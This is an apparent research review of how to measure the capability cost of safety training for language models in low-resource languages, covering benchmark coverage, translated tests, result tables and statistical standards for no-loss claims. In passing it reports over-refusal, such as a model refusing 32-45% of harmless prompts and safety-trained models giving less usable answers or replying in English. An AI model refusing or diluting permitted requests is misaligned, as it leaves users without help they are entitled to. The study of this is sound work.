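# Measuring what safety training costs a language model in languages with few benchmarks

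## What a claim of no capability loss says, and what there is to test it with

A large language model learns to predict what comes next in a text by training on large amounts of writing, and it can then answer questions, translate, write and reason. Before releasing a model, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse to help with acts such as poisoning or fraud. This training adjusts the same numerical weights that the model's other abilities depend on, so it may damage those abilities unintentionally. Researchers call this damage the alignment tax, or the capability cost of safety training.

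Developers and researchers often report that safety training caused little or no capability loss. Readers can check this claim against a very large number of tests in English, but there are few tests in Hausa, Khmer or Quechua, and many of those are translated from English.

Safety training usually runs in two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, people or another model write requests together with suitable answers, refusals included, and the model learns to make those answers more probable. The second stage is preference optimisation. Here the data are pairs of answers to the same request, with a mark for the one a rater preferred. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate model learns from the pairs to give any answer a score, and the language model then learns to earn high scores without straying too far from where it started:

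$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is a request from the training set *D*, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the score. The model in training is π, and π₀ is the same model before this stage. KL measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give answers, and β sets how heavily that difference counts. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, does not use the scoring model but still restrains π from moving away from π₀.

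The restraint in this formula applies only to requests in the training set, *D*. If *D* contains no Hausa, nothing in the formula directly keeps the model's Hausa from changing, and *D* is mostly English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, reports that safety training rarely happens outside English and that where it does, it covers a handful of well-resourced languages. One exception, described in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), is work in Hindi by Paul and colleagues (2025), which ran both stages on preference data translated by a large model. After quality filtering, 40,000 examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. For most languages, though, a no-loss claim is about whether safety training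 in English has, as a side effect, changed what the model can do in a language the training left out.

Write *S*ₗ(*M*) for the score of model *M* on some set of tests in language *L*. The quantity at issue is then

$$\Delta_L = S_L(M_{\text{after}}) - S_L(M_{\text{before}})$$

A negative Δ is a measured loss of capability, and a no-loss claim means that Δ is zero or close to it. If a model answered 61% of the questions correctly before safety training and 60% after, Δ is minus one point. Whether that counts as "no loss" depends on how much loss is acceptable, which few reports state in advance. The definition also requires two models that differ only in safety training. Such pairs are hard to obtain because developers often teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones in the same run. Δ is also a difference between scores, so it reflects a difference in ability only to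 the extent that the tests measure that ability.

### The alignment tax, measured mostly in English

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They began each request with a long prompt that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant at work, and also trained models to behave as if the prompt were there. On tests of word prediction and Python programming, small models did somewhat worse and large ones hardly changed.

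*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a clearer loss. Its InstructGPT models, made from GPT-3 by the two stages described above, scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests. In SQuAD and DROP, the model answers questions about a passage; in HellaSwag, it picks the most likely continuation of a scene; and in another test, it translates French into English. Mixing some of the original pretraining text into the preference stage made the losses considerably smaller. Only the translation test involved a language other than English, and it required the model to read French but not to write it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) reported that its small models lost ability while the two largest gained some. A reader in 2022 could reasonably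 conclude that the loss was limited to small models or caused by careless training.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, then tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The training reduced both harmful answers and accuracy. Accuracy fell much more when the safety examples were curt refusals than when they contained reasoning. The loss therefore depends on the training method and the ability tested, and a developer who had tested only simple reading questions might well have seen no loss. All these tests were in English.

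Most later work on other languages introduces a new method and claims that it causes no capability loss. Lemofouet and colleagues describe several examples in their review of 50 studies. Shin and Hwang (2026) looked for the layers that carry safety behaviour in a model trained for a well-resourced language, and transplanted them into a model specialised in a low-resource one. The resulting model was safer on a multilingual test of harmful requests and kept its performance on three general tests (MMMLU, Belebele and MGSM). Liang and colleagues (2026) edited a small set of weights, tried the edit in eight languages, and reported a negligible effect on general reasoning. Banerjee and colleagues (2025) steered only the components of a model that contributed to harmful output in a given language, and reported that the model maintained the quality of its language.

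These results are encouraging, but they are not quite about safety training, since each method intervenes in a finished model and changes little of it. In the first result, the evidence that no capability was lost in the low-resource language comes from three tests whose questions were first written in English. MMMLU is a translated set of exam questions, MGSM is a translated set of school arithmetic problems, and Belebele is a reading test in 122 language varieties.

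### Low-resource languages and the tests they have

"Low-resource" has more than one meaning. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) distinguishes a shortage of training text from a shortage of tests, and both from a shortage of the institutions and annotators who could produce either. The number of speakers doesn't determine any of these. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. A language can have a fair amount of training text and hardly any tests, or the reverse. For measuring capability loss, it is sensible to use the term broadly, for any language with little digital text, training data or test material.

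A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a fixed scoring method. A translated benchmark is written in one language, usually English, and then translated into others. For example, professional translators translated the English items of XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A native benchmark is written in the language it tests. TyDi QA, for example, consists of information-seeking questions collected directly in each language. Translation is cheaper because one set of items serves dozens of languages, and it makes scores look comparable across languages. However, it introduces translationese, which is wording a native writer would not choose, and it carries over the English writers' choices about what to ask.

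Many of these tests are multiple choice, and a common way to mark them is likelihood scoring. Here is an invented item in Hausa as the scoring program would present it to a model:

```
Mene ne babban birnin Najeriya?
A. Legas
B. Abuja
C. Kano
D. Kaduna
Amsa:
```

The question is "What is the capital of Nigeria?" and the last line is the word "Answer". The model writes nothing in reply. The program looks up how probable the model finds each of the four letters as the next piece of text, and marks the item correct if B comes out highest. Suppose the probabilities were these, before and after safety training (the numbers are made up):

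| Next letter | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Both versions of the model get the item right, so Δ for this item is zero, even though the second version gives the correct letter a much lower probability. Neither version has had to write any Hausa. Some tests compare the probability of each option's full text instead of its letter, usually with a correction for length. If a developer does not expose the probabilities, testers extract the letter from an answer the model writes.

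### How thin the tests are

Many multilingual benchmarks exist, but they are spread unevenly across languages and abilities. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, estimate that the ones they surveyed cost about $11 million. News supplied 17% of the content and social media 13.3%, while little came from medicine and law, where a lost ability would matter a lot to a user.

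The most detailed count is in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026), which audited 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. A language model extracted the facts about each dataset from the papers, and the researchers checked them by hand. They found the benchmarks through the literature, leaderboards and community collections, so a language missing from the audit may still have a small test. But these are the tests a developer is likely to know about, and they cover about 3% of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Oceania has over 1,400 living languages, and the audit includes two of them.

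The paper's headline figure for the share of languages that appear in only one benchmark needs correcting. The abstract gives it as 36%, while the body reports that "48 of 219 languages (37%)" appear in only one dataset, and 48 of 219 is 22%. A draft that Uppadhyay and colleagues circulated in April 2026 seems to explain the error. It lists 48 languages (22%) that appear in a single dataset and 82 (37%) that appear in a single benchmark, which may include several datasets. These figures are consistent with each other and are the ones to use. The benchmark figure matters more for a claim of no loss, because for those 82 languages, all the evidence these 51 benchmarks can provide about a loss comes from one project, with one set of choices about translation and scoring.

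Many of the languages in the audit have tests for only a few types of task. The auditors sorted the 219 languages into six classes by resources, and two-thirds fall into the bottom two. The ten best-served languages have tests for a median of 14 types of task, while the 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have tests for one to three. The figures below, from Uppadhyay and colleagues, show what the tests are about at the two ends of the scale. Each figure is a share of all the pairings of a dataset with a language in that class.

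| Type of task | Best-served class | Least-resourced class |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 8% | 29% |
| Sentiment and other classification | 8% | 25% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 11% | 2% |
| Coding | 8% | 1% |
| Following instructions | 9% | 1% |
| Safety and toxicity | 7% | 1% |

The least-resourced class has only 177 such pairings, so 1% is about two of them. More than half of its tests measure translation or text classification. Mathematics and reasoning, where Huang and colleagues found the safety tax in English, account for 2%. If safety training did the same damage to reasoning in one of these languages, most likely no existing test could detect it.

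Of all the pairings of a test dataset with a language, 56% are translations from English, 36% are native and 8% are partial adaptations. The native share is higher when counted by dataset, with 53% of the 242 datasets being original work and 35% translations. The two counts differ because a translated dataset tends to cover many languages and a native one only a few. The least-resourced languages also have the lowest native share, about 20% of their pairings, compared with about 40% for the best-served languages.

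Even these figures may overstate the native share. The auditors credit the high share in sub-Saharan Africa partly to IrokoBench, whose three test sets are human translations of English ones. They describe it as built from scratch, although they note, when testing for contamination (the presence of test items in training data), that the English part of its arithmetic set is identical to the original English problems. It is hard to say how much this one label affects the totals.

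Some low-resource languages have good native tests, and Mustafa and Wu judge that writing such tests is a more established practice for general ability than for safety. Of the 27 safety benchmarks they reviewed, seven mainly target low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten capability benchmarks. They chose those ten as examples of method, so the capability figure is not an estimate for the whole field. It also includes translated tests, such as IrokoBench and AmericasNLI, which covers indigenous languages of the Americas. But AfriQA, one of the ten, uses questions collected from speakers of African languages, which shows that researchers know how to write native tests.

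### What developers report by language

Developers rarely use these benchmarks. Uppadhyay and colleagues also reviewed the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases between 2024 and 2026, of which 15 were open-weight (anyone can download the model) and eight were closed. For eight of the 23 releases (35%), these documents included no results on any multilingual dataset. They listed the languages tested for 11 of the open releases and one of the closed ones. The most popular multilingual datasets were INCLUDE (questions from local exams), FLORES-200 (translation) and MGSM (arithmetic), each of which appeared in only four reports. AfroBench and MILU, large test suites for African and Indian languages respectively, were almost entirely unused.

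Safety results are even scarcer. Only four of the 23 releases reported any for languages other than English: Cohere's Tiny Aya and Command A, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A claim that safety training caused no capability loss in a language is only interesting if the training had an effect in that language, and readers cannot tell whether it did for the other 19 releases.

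Individual models vary a lot around these averages. Cohere reported results in between 23 and 70 languages for its Aya models, which it built for multilingual use. Sarvam, an Indian developer, trained a model on 22 Indian languages, but its published evaluation centred on its own new benchmark, with another language model as the judge, so the results are hard to compare with others. Kimi K2.5's developers described it as very English-centric.

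Even if every developer published a full table of scores by language, it would supply only *S*ₗ(*M*) for the finished model, which is one of the two numbers in the definition of Δ. The comparisons developers publish are mostly with an earlier product. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, Anthropic lists multilingual tasks among the areas it tested and describes the model as substantially stronger than Claude Opus 4.8 "across the board". That may be right and still leave the capability loss from safety training unknown. If better pretraining added five points in Yoruba and safety training then removed two, the table would show only a three-point gain over the old model. Only the developer can test a closed model as it was before safety training. Outsiders can sometimes do this for an open-weight model, provided the developer has also released that earlier version.

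Governments and companies have begun to treat the shortage of tests as a problem. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, one of which is titled "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*, in Telecom Live, lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The Frontier Model Forum interprets the pledge as covering new evaluations for under-represented languages, which the audit would suggest funding first. The pledge is voluntary, and *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All*, in Tech Policy Press, warns that it could turn into a box-checking exercise without more researchers and money. Its stated aim is that AI systems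 should be effective "across languages, cultures, and real-world use cases", which concerns the quality of the released model. A company could therefore meet the pledge in full, with excellent native tests in fifty languages, without ever publishing a score from before safety training.

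## Three views of what unchanged benchmark scores show

Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 61% of a test's Yoruba questions correctly before safety training and 60.8% afterwards. Some researchers would conclude that the training did very little harm. Others would suspect a real loss in something the test doesn't measure, such as the ability to write natural Yoruba. Still others would say the result is inconclusive, because nobody worked out how large a loss the test could have missed.

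### The cost is small

Researchers who propose a new way to make models safer in many languages usually take this view, at least about their own method. Three recent studies report scores that are used to support it.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) publish the most detailed benchmark results in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*. Their method aims to make a model refuse harmful requests in other languages as it does in English, using one copy of the model to teach another. The teacher copy gets a harmful request in Bengali, for example, along with an English translation and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student copy gets only the Bengali request and learns to answer as the teacher would. The student trains on its own answers in the "on-policy" version of the method and on the teacher's answers in the "off-policy" version.

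They applied both versions to four models with seven or eight billion parameters, using requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. Their capability tests were MMMLU (exam questions) in 15 languages and MGSM (school arithmetic) in 11. MGSM has 250 problems in each language. They don't give a number for MMMLU, but the English exam it translates has about 14,000 questions. The average scores, in per cent, were:

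| Model | MMMLU before | On-policy | Off-policy | MGSM before | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.26 | 58.80 | 58.25 | 63.89 | 63.89 | 60.44 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 64.65 | 66.76 | 66.88 | 64.87 | 74.04 | 75.53 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 32.05 | 31.97 | 31.61 | 10.95 | 12.80 | 10.55 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 48.17 | 48.16 | 46.57 | 56.04 | 58.11 | 55.89 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that the method preserves general abilities well. The averages for the on-policy version support this, since none of them falls by more than a tenth of a point. The off-policy version did worse. It lowered Qwen-2.5's average in arithmetic by about three and a half points, and the scores for single languages show that even this average is misleading. The table below gives some of these scores for Qwen-2.5. Its last column is for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safe answers in the same four languages,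 which the researchers ran for comparison.

| MGSM, Qwen-2.5-7B | Before | On-policy | Off-policy | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90.0 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| French | 27.2 | 26.4 | 39.6 | 31.2 |
| Thai | 76.8 | 76.8 | 57.2 | 25.2 |
| Bengali | 66.4 | 66.8 | 64.4 | 29.2 |
| Swahili | 14.0 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Average of all 11 | 63.9 | 63.9 | 60.4 | 53.0 |

After off-policy training, the model solved 143 of the 250 Thai problems, down from 192. In the average, a rise in French offsets part of that fall, but the rise may not reflect better arithmetic. A model that solves 88% of the problems in German and 27% of the same problems in French probably has trouble with the form of its French answers, not with arithmetic. Qwen-3's large gains probably have a similar explanation, since it scored 52% in English and 84% in Spanish before training, and learning to refuse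 harmful requests is unlikely to have taught it arithmetic.

The fine-tuning column deserves more attention than the paper gives it. English rose slightly while Thai fell by more than 50 points and Bengali by 37, although Bengali was one of the training languages. This is the clearest sign in the three studies that safety training can damage other languages without damaging English. It also indirectly supports the view that the damage is small, because it shows that a translated test can detect a large loss when there is one. The scores don't show whether the model lost the ability to do the sums or only stopped giving its answers in the expected form.

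Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, do not train the model at all. They look for the few internal units that respond most differently to harmful and harmless requests, and compute a change to the weights feeding those units. They choose the change so that harmful requests in other languages produce a pattern closer to the English one, while harmless requests have nearly the same effect as before. The result therefore bears on safety training only indirectly. They tested seven small models, again on MGSM and a multilingual version of the exam questions:

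| Model | MGSM before | After | Exam questions before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.58 | 18.36 | 26.54 | 27.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.76 | 32.76 | 37.10 | 37.00 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 7.75 | 5.27 | 32.71 | 31.01 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 20.95 | 20.33 | 41.63 | 41.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.53 | 25.13 | 41.58 | 41.89 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.02 | 30.91 | 47.18 | 44.87 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.00 | 31.56 | 49.37 | 49.19 |

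Liang and colleagues call the effect on these scores negligible. That seems right for Llama-3.2-3B, but arithmetic scores fell in six of the seven models and rose in none, and the smallest model lost almost a third of its score. If the edit made no difference and rises were as likely as falls, all six scores that changed would fall about once in 64 tries. The models are related to one another, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from independent models would be.

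The study covers eight languages but reports only average capability scores, without results for individual languages or the number of questions. The standard MGSM has no Vietnamese, Indonesian or Hebrew version, so the arithmetic average probably leaves out these three. The edit didn't make the two Llama models safer in Hebrew, so finding no capability loss there would mean little. The smaller model gave unsafe answers to 109 of 313 harmful requests before the edit and 115 after it.

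The third study comes closest to the situation that matters, in which a developer teaches a model to refuse and then checks what else has changed. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani built RefusEU, a training set of harmful requests in 12 European languages, each paired with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to avoid. They started from two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from which other people had already removed the tendency to refuse. They used direct preference optimisation to restore it, training four versions of each model: one on all 12 languages, one on six well-resourced ones, one on English alone, and one on everything except English.

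The study measured general ability with Global MMLU, another translation of the same exam. Global MMLU covers nine of the study's 12 languages, and the study added Chinese and Korean. The other three languages, Slovak, Slovenian and Latvian, have no score, and they make up half of those the study classes as low-resource. The study doesn't state the number of questions, but it used the full version of the test, which is about as long as the English exam.

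The changes were very small. When training used all 12 languages, the average over the 11 tested languages fell from 52.35% to 52.04% in the smaller model and from 72.97% to 72.73% in the larger one. Krasnodębska and colleagues report that losses stayed below 0.006 (0.6 percentage points) with two exceptions, but their full results contain three in 88 comparisons: Korean (0.70 points) and Portuguese (0.61) in the smaller model, and Lithuanian (0.74) in the larger. All three come from training on all 12 languages, where scores fell in 21 of 22 cases. These cases are not independent, since the questions are the same in every language and each model came from a single run. Still, the pattern suggests a tiny loss rather than none.

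The baseline for these comparisons is the models with refusals removed, not Meta's released models. After training on all 12 languages, the smaller model scored 1.4 points below its released version on average and 2.9 points below in Korean. Most of that gap appeared when the refusals were removed, before the new training.

None of the three studies specifies in advance how large a drop in scores would count as a loss, and none reports repeating a training run to see how much the scores vary by chance.

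Still, there is a good argument for trusting such comparisons, even with poor tests. Write *A* for the score a model would get on a flawless test in some language, and *e* for the amount by which the flaws of the real test move that score. The measured change is then

$$\Delta_L = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) + (e_{\text{after}} - e_{\text{before}})$$

If the flaws affect both versions of the model equally, the second bracket is zero. Suppose bad translation makes 12 of the 250 Thai problems impossible to solve. The model fails them both before and after training, so both scores are nearly five points too low, but the gap between them hardly changes. A test can therefore show fairly well whether a model's Thai got worse, even if it is a poor measure of how good that Thai is. The argument doesn't cover errors that affect the two versions differently, and whether translated tests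 produce many of those is a separate question.

A further argument is that models share much of their knowledge and reasoning across languages. If a model uses the same internal mechanisms to add in Lithuanian as in English, safety training can't ruin its Lithuanian arithmetic without also doing visible damage in English, which has many tests. Some evidence supports this. In the examples that Qin and colleagues print, Qwen-3 reasons in English about a request in Swahili. When Liang and colleagues amplified the units that respond to harmful requests in English, models gave fewer harmful answers in several other languages too. In the RefusEU experiments, training on English alone changed the Lithuanian exam score by less than a tenth of a point in either model.

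But the sharing is only partial. Liang and colleagues also found that the units involved in safety overlap less between English and low-resource languages than among well-resourced ones. Qwen-2.5's Thai and Bengali scores are a more direct counterexample, since they collapsed under ordinary fine-tuning while the English score rose. A developer who tested only in English would have reported a small gain. So shared knowledge is a reason to expect small losses in many cases, but it can't replace a test in the language itself.

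### The losses are in things the tests do not measure

The main objection, from Yoon, Park and Ritter's *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), is that standard harmless tasks "rarely trigger the model's safety mechanisms". Safety training teaches a model when to refuse, add a warning or leave out details. A question about the boiling point of water or the price of six apples calls for none of these. The model can answer it exactly as before even if it has become evasive about medicines, pesticides or the police, which people have ordinary reasons to ask about.

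Yoon and colleagues accept that ordinary tests can register side effects of training, such as forgotten knowledge, but argue that these tests miss the loss of helpfulness that arises when the trained behaviour is active. They look for this loss using harmless requests that sound dangerous, and measure it with a metric they call Safety Cost, which is how often a judge finds the model without safety training more helpful. Much of the loss they find comes not from refusals but from cases where both versions of the model answer and the safety-trained one tends to give less usable information.

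*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) provides evidence only about refusals, which tests of arithmetic or school knowledge don't measure. It scores models on harmful prompts and on matching harmless ones, because a model can look very safe by refusing everything. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused between 32% and 45% of the harmless prompts. Only a few of the models were both hard to misuse and willing to answer harmless requests.

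The way the tests are scored can also hide damage to the model's writing. With likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing, so such damage cannot affect the score. MGSM asks the model to write out a solution, but the scoring program checks only the final number. A solution with the right number could therefore get full marks even if the explanation were in broken Thai or in English.

The three studies that support the small-cost view contain good examples of this, which is perhaps the strongest argument for the objection. In the self-distillation study, off-policy training raised Qwen-3's score on Swahili arithmetic problems from 31% to 42% and barely changed its Swahili exam score. However, GPT-4o classified 57% of the same model's replies to harmful requests in Swahili as invalid, meaning that they were not natural sentences or had nothing to do with the request. Qin and colleagues attribute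 this to the model's weak Swahili before training, and they may be right. In an example they print, the original model repeats the same three words over and over. But they don't report how many replies were invalid before training, so nobody can tell whether training made the writing worse. The case does show that a model's benchmark scores in a language can rise while most of its answers to one kind of request are unusable.

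In the RefusEU study, the smaller model replied in French to 97.9% of harmful French requests before training and 22.3% after training on all 12 languages. Its French exam score fell by 0.16 points. Most of the replies after training were refusals, and a model can refuse in English without having lost the ability to write French. Users who read no English are still worse off, because they can't read those refusals.

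Krasnodębska and colleagues also had a language model rate answers to 50 everyday tasks in each language, such as rephrasing a sentence or writing a polite request. It marked each answer out of five for fluency and for correctness, meaning whether the answer did what the task asked. In the larger model, after training on all 12 languages, correctness fell from 4.04 to 2.76 in Lithuanian and from 4.04 to 2.58 in Latvian, while fluency rose a little in both. The Lithuanian exam score fell by less than one point, so if the marks are right, it barely reflected the model's decline on everyday tasks. The smaller model's marks are less trustworthy because, in each of the six low-resource languages, its starting marks for fluency and correctness are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

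A side experiment by Liang and colleagues shows that a multiple-choice test alone can miss severe damage to a model. When they computed their edit for Llama-3.2-1B from poorly chosen harmless examples, the model's arithmetic score dropped from 18.58% to 0.11%, but its score on the multiple-choice exam questions dropped only from 26.54% to 24.21%. Guessing among four options earns about 25%, so the exam score was already close to chance before the edit and had little room to fall. Small models in low-resource languages are often in this position. LLaMA-2, for example, solved none of the Telugu arithmetic problems before or after its safety training.

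Researchers don't divide neatly into camps on this question. NASK, the Polish research institute behind RefusEU, describes general abilities as "largely preserved" on the project's web page. It also says there that combining several measures can reveal "trade-offs invisible under single-metric reporting". Both statements fit the data, since the first is about exam scores and the second is about the other measures.

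The weakness of this view is that its holders can always point to another unmeasured ability. If fluency turns out to be fine, they can suggest that politeness or a dialect has suffered. The objection is useful only if they name a particular loss and someone measures it. Yoon and colleagues measured specific losses in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and the RefusEU study did so in European languages. Even the smallest of those European languages are used in newspapers and parliaments and have a good deal of text online. Neither study covers an African language. There is strong evidence that ordinary tests miss important things, but much weaker evidence about how much users of the least-resourced languages lose.

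### Neither a cost nor its absence has been shown

On the third view, an unchanged benchmark score counts as evidence of no loss only once evaluators have stated how large a loss the test would have detected. Similarly, a bathroom scale gives the same reading whether or not you have a letter in your pocket, because the letter is too light for the scale to detect.

The clearest statement of this view comes from work on compression, in which developers store a model's weights less precisely to make it smaller and cheaper to run. They often say that the compressed model shows "negligible degradation". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) classifies this as an equivalence claim, which requires the claimant to declare a margin (the largest difference that would still count as none), choose a statistical test that can reject any difference beyond the margin, and use enough test items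 for the test to work. The study audited 16 sources that make such claims. It checked only whether the published evaluation was enough to support them, and did not call any of them false.

The audit also shows why a small change in the total is poor evidence that little has changed. Across 1,707 comparisons of two versions of a model on the same task, the share of items that only one version got right was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. For example, if a model loses three items in a hundred and gains two others, its score falls by one point although five answers have changed. The total doesn't show whether the three lost items have something in common, such as all being about medicine.

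Two other works apply the same logic to their own results. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, points out that failing to reject the hypothesis of no effect doesn't establish that there is none. It also warns that with more than eleven thousand trials, a statistical test will detect an effect far too small to matter. The study therefore reports the tightest bound on the effect that its data support, so readers can decide whether an effect of that size would matter to them.

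*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a no-loss claim that someone with this view could accept. It examines whether training models to assess their own abilities changed which questions they could answer. With 500 to 700 questions in each comparison, the data ruled out more than about two or three percentage points of extra change in the labels "can answer" and "cannot answer". The paper concludes that the training preserved the models' abilities "within the resolution of this evaluation" and notes that smaller changes may have gone undetected.

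None of these works is about safety training, let alone in Hausa or Khmer, but the argument applies to any kind of training. All three studies behind the view that the loss is small fall short of the argument's standard. The sparse-editing paper gives no numerical threshold for "negligible" and applies the word to a loss of 2.3 points on the exam questions in one model. The RefusEU paper's figure of 0.006 can't serve as a margin because it describes results the researchers had already seen, and a margin chosen that way will almost always be wide enough.

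The burden of proof should fall on whoever claims there was no loss, partly because often only the developer can run the comparison. The more important reason is that weak tests seldom detect a loss. If failing to find a loss were enough to show that there was none, a developer could make its strongest claims about the languages with the fewest and smallest tests, and reassure their speakers with little evidence.

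Researchers can meet this standard with a claim about named tests and a stated margin, for instance that accuracy on MGSM in Thai fell by less than three points. They can check the claim with a non-inferiority test, though whether existing benchmarks have enough items for one is an empirical question. They do not have to prove that the model has lost nothing, which people who think the loss is small reasonably say is impossible because there is no end to the abilities one could test. Those people also argue that a standard no one can meet will be ignored.

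This view also overstates its case in one sense. Failing to find a difference is some evidence that there is none, despite the common claim that it isn't, and the strength of that evidence depends on the size of the loss in question. If a test would register a 20-point loss nine times out of ten, an unchanged score cuts the odds of such a loss to about a tenth of what they were. The unchanged Thai score after on-policy self-distillation is decent evidence against the kind of collapse that ordinary fine-tuning caused in the same model on the same 250 problems, but very weak evidence against a one-point loss.

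To be consistent, someone who holds the third view has to apply the same standard to claims of a loss. The fall in Lithuanian correctness was measured on 50 tasks, with one automatic judge and one training run. The 20-point fall in Thai arithmetic also comes from a single run, although chance in the choice of problems can't plausibly explain a fall that large.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, which may differ between languages. The argument that a test's flaws cancel out holds only if they affect the model equally before and after safety training, so it matters whether a translated benchmark can detect a loss at all and which of its errors don't cancel. Contamination is a particular concern because a model that has memorised the test items might keep its score while losing the ability the test is meant to measure.

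Even if the tests are sound in these respects, their size limits what they can show. Someone who would tolerate a five-point loss needs far fewer items than someone who would tolerate only half a point, so MGSM's 250 problems may be enough for the first but not the second.

Finding the losses that even a larger and cleaner benchmark would miss requires examining what models write, first for fluency and then for the right level of politeness and the dialect of the person asking. Safety training may not have caused the losses this reveals. Developers usually train a model for several things at once, and the RefusEU models lost more when their refusals were removed than when they were restored. Most of the evidence about writing quality also comes from automatic judges, which may be unreliable in languages such as Latvian or Swahili. Human judges would be better, if researchers can find and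 pay enough of them.

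## Whether a translated benchmark can register a loss

Researchers use benchmarks to rank models and to measure change in a single model. Most research on translated benchmarks is about ranking. Researchers score a few dozen models on a translated test and a native one, then check whether the order is the same. A claim that safety training caused no loss is about change in one model. The models in a ranking study may differ by fifty points, while one model's score may change by only one or two points after safety training, so a test that easily separates large models from tiny ones could still miss the change.

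A flaw in a translated benchmark doesn't affect the measured change if it lowers the scores before and after safety training by the same amount. But some flaws also make the benchmark less sensitive to a loss, and comparing the two scores doesn't correct for that.

### How broken items shrink a loss

Suppose a share *f* of the items is broken, meaning that a model's chance of getting them right no longer depends on the ability under test. A mistranslation may have removed the correct answer, for example, so that every model has to guess. If *A* is the model's accuracy on the sound items and *g* its accuracy on the broken ones, its score is

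$$S = (1-f)\,A + f\,g$$

Since *g* is the same before and after training, it drops out of the comparison:

$$\Delta = (1-f)\,(A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}})$$

A true loss of *d* points therefore appears as (1 − *f*)*d*. If 30% of the items are broken, a 5-point loss appears as 3.5 points. In the earlier example of 12 impossible problems out of 250, *f* is about 0.05, so the measured loss is only about 5% smaller than the true loss.

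A wrong answer key hides more of a loss than an item no model can solve. When a model forgets the answer to a four-option question and guesses instead, its average score on that question falls from 1 to 0.25 if the key is right but rises from 0 to 0.25 if the key is wrong. If a tenth of the keys are wrong, a 5-point loss appears as about 4.3 points, compared with 4.5 if a tenth of the items were unsolvable instead.

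The formula assumes that training doesn't change how well the model handles the flaws, which may be false. *Is It Good Data for Multilingual Instruction Tuning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that training on translated text raises scores on translated tests. Some safety training uses translated text, including the Hindi preference data described earlier. Such training might make a model better at reading translationese, and its score on a translated test could then hold steady while its grasp of ordinary Hindi got worse. A before-and-after comparison on a translated test couldn't rule out this possibility.

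### How many items are broken

Two audits from 2026 give a rough idea of *f*. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 250 items from each of 12 benchmarks that developers use for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, labelled every sampled item as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Flawed" covered errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary, and "severely flawed" covered wrong answers and very poor translations.

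The results varied widely. In HellaSwag, the scene-continuation test, none of the 250 machine-translated items was valid. Icelandic has two versions of ARC, a set of American school science questions, both translated by the same language model. In one version, 20% of items were valid and 37% were severely flawed. In the other, 55% were valid and 7% were severely flawed. WinoGrande, a common-sense test that people had translated and adapted for Iceland, had no severely flawed items in the sample.

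One item in Belebele, the reading test, has place names as its options, and the correct answer is Turkey. The Icelandic version gives *kalkúnn*, the bird. The Belebele paper says that people translated the test without machine help, but no fluent translator would make this mistake. In one of the ARC versions, Louis Pasteur appears as "Louis Guðmundsson" in a question about his treatment of milk, apparently because the translating model replaced foreign surnames with Icelandic ones. A model could still answer that question from the reference to bacteria in milk, so a severe flaw doesn't always make an item unanswerable.

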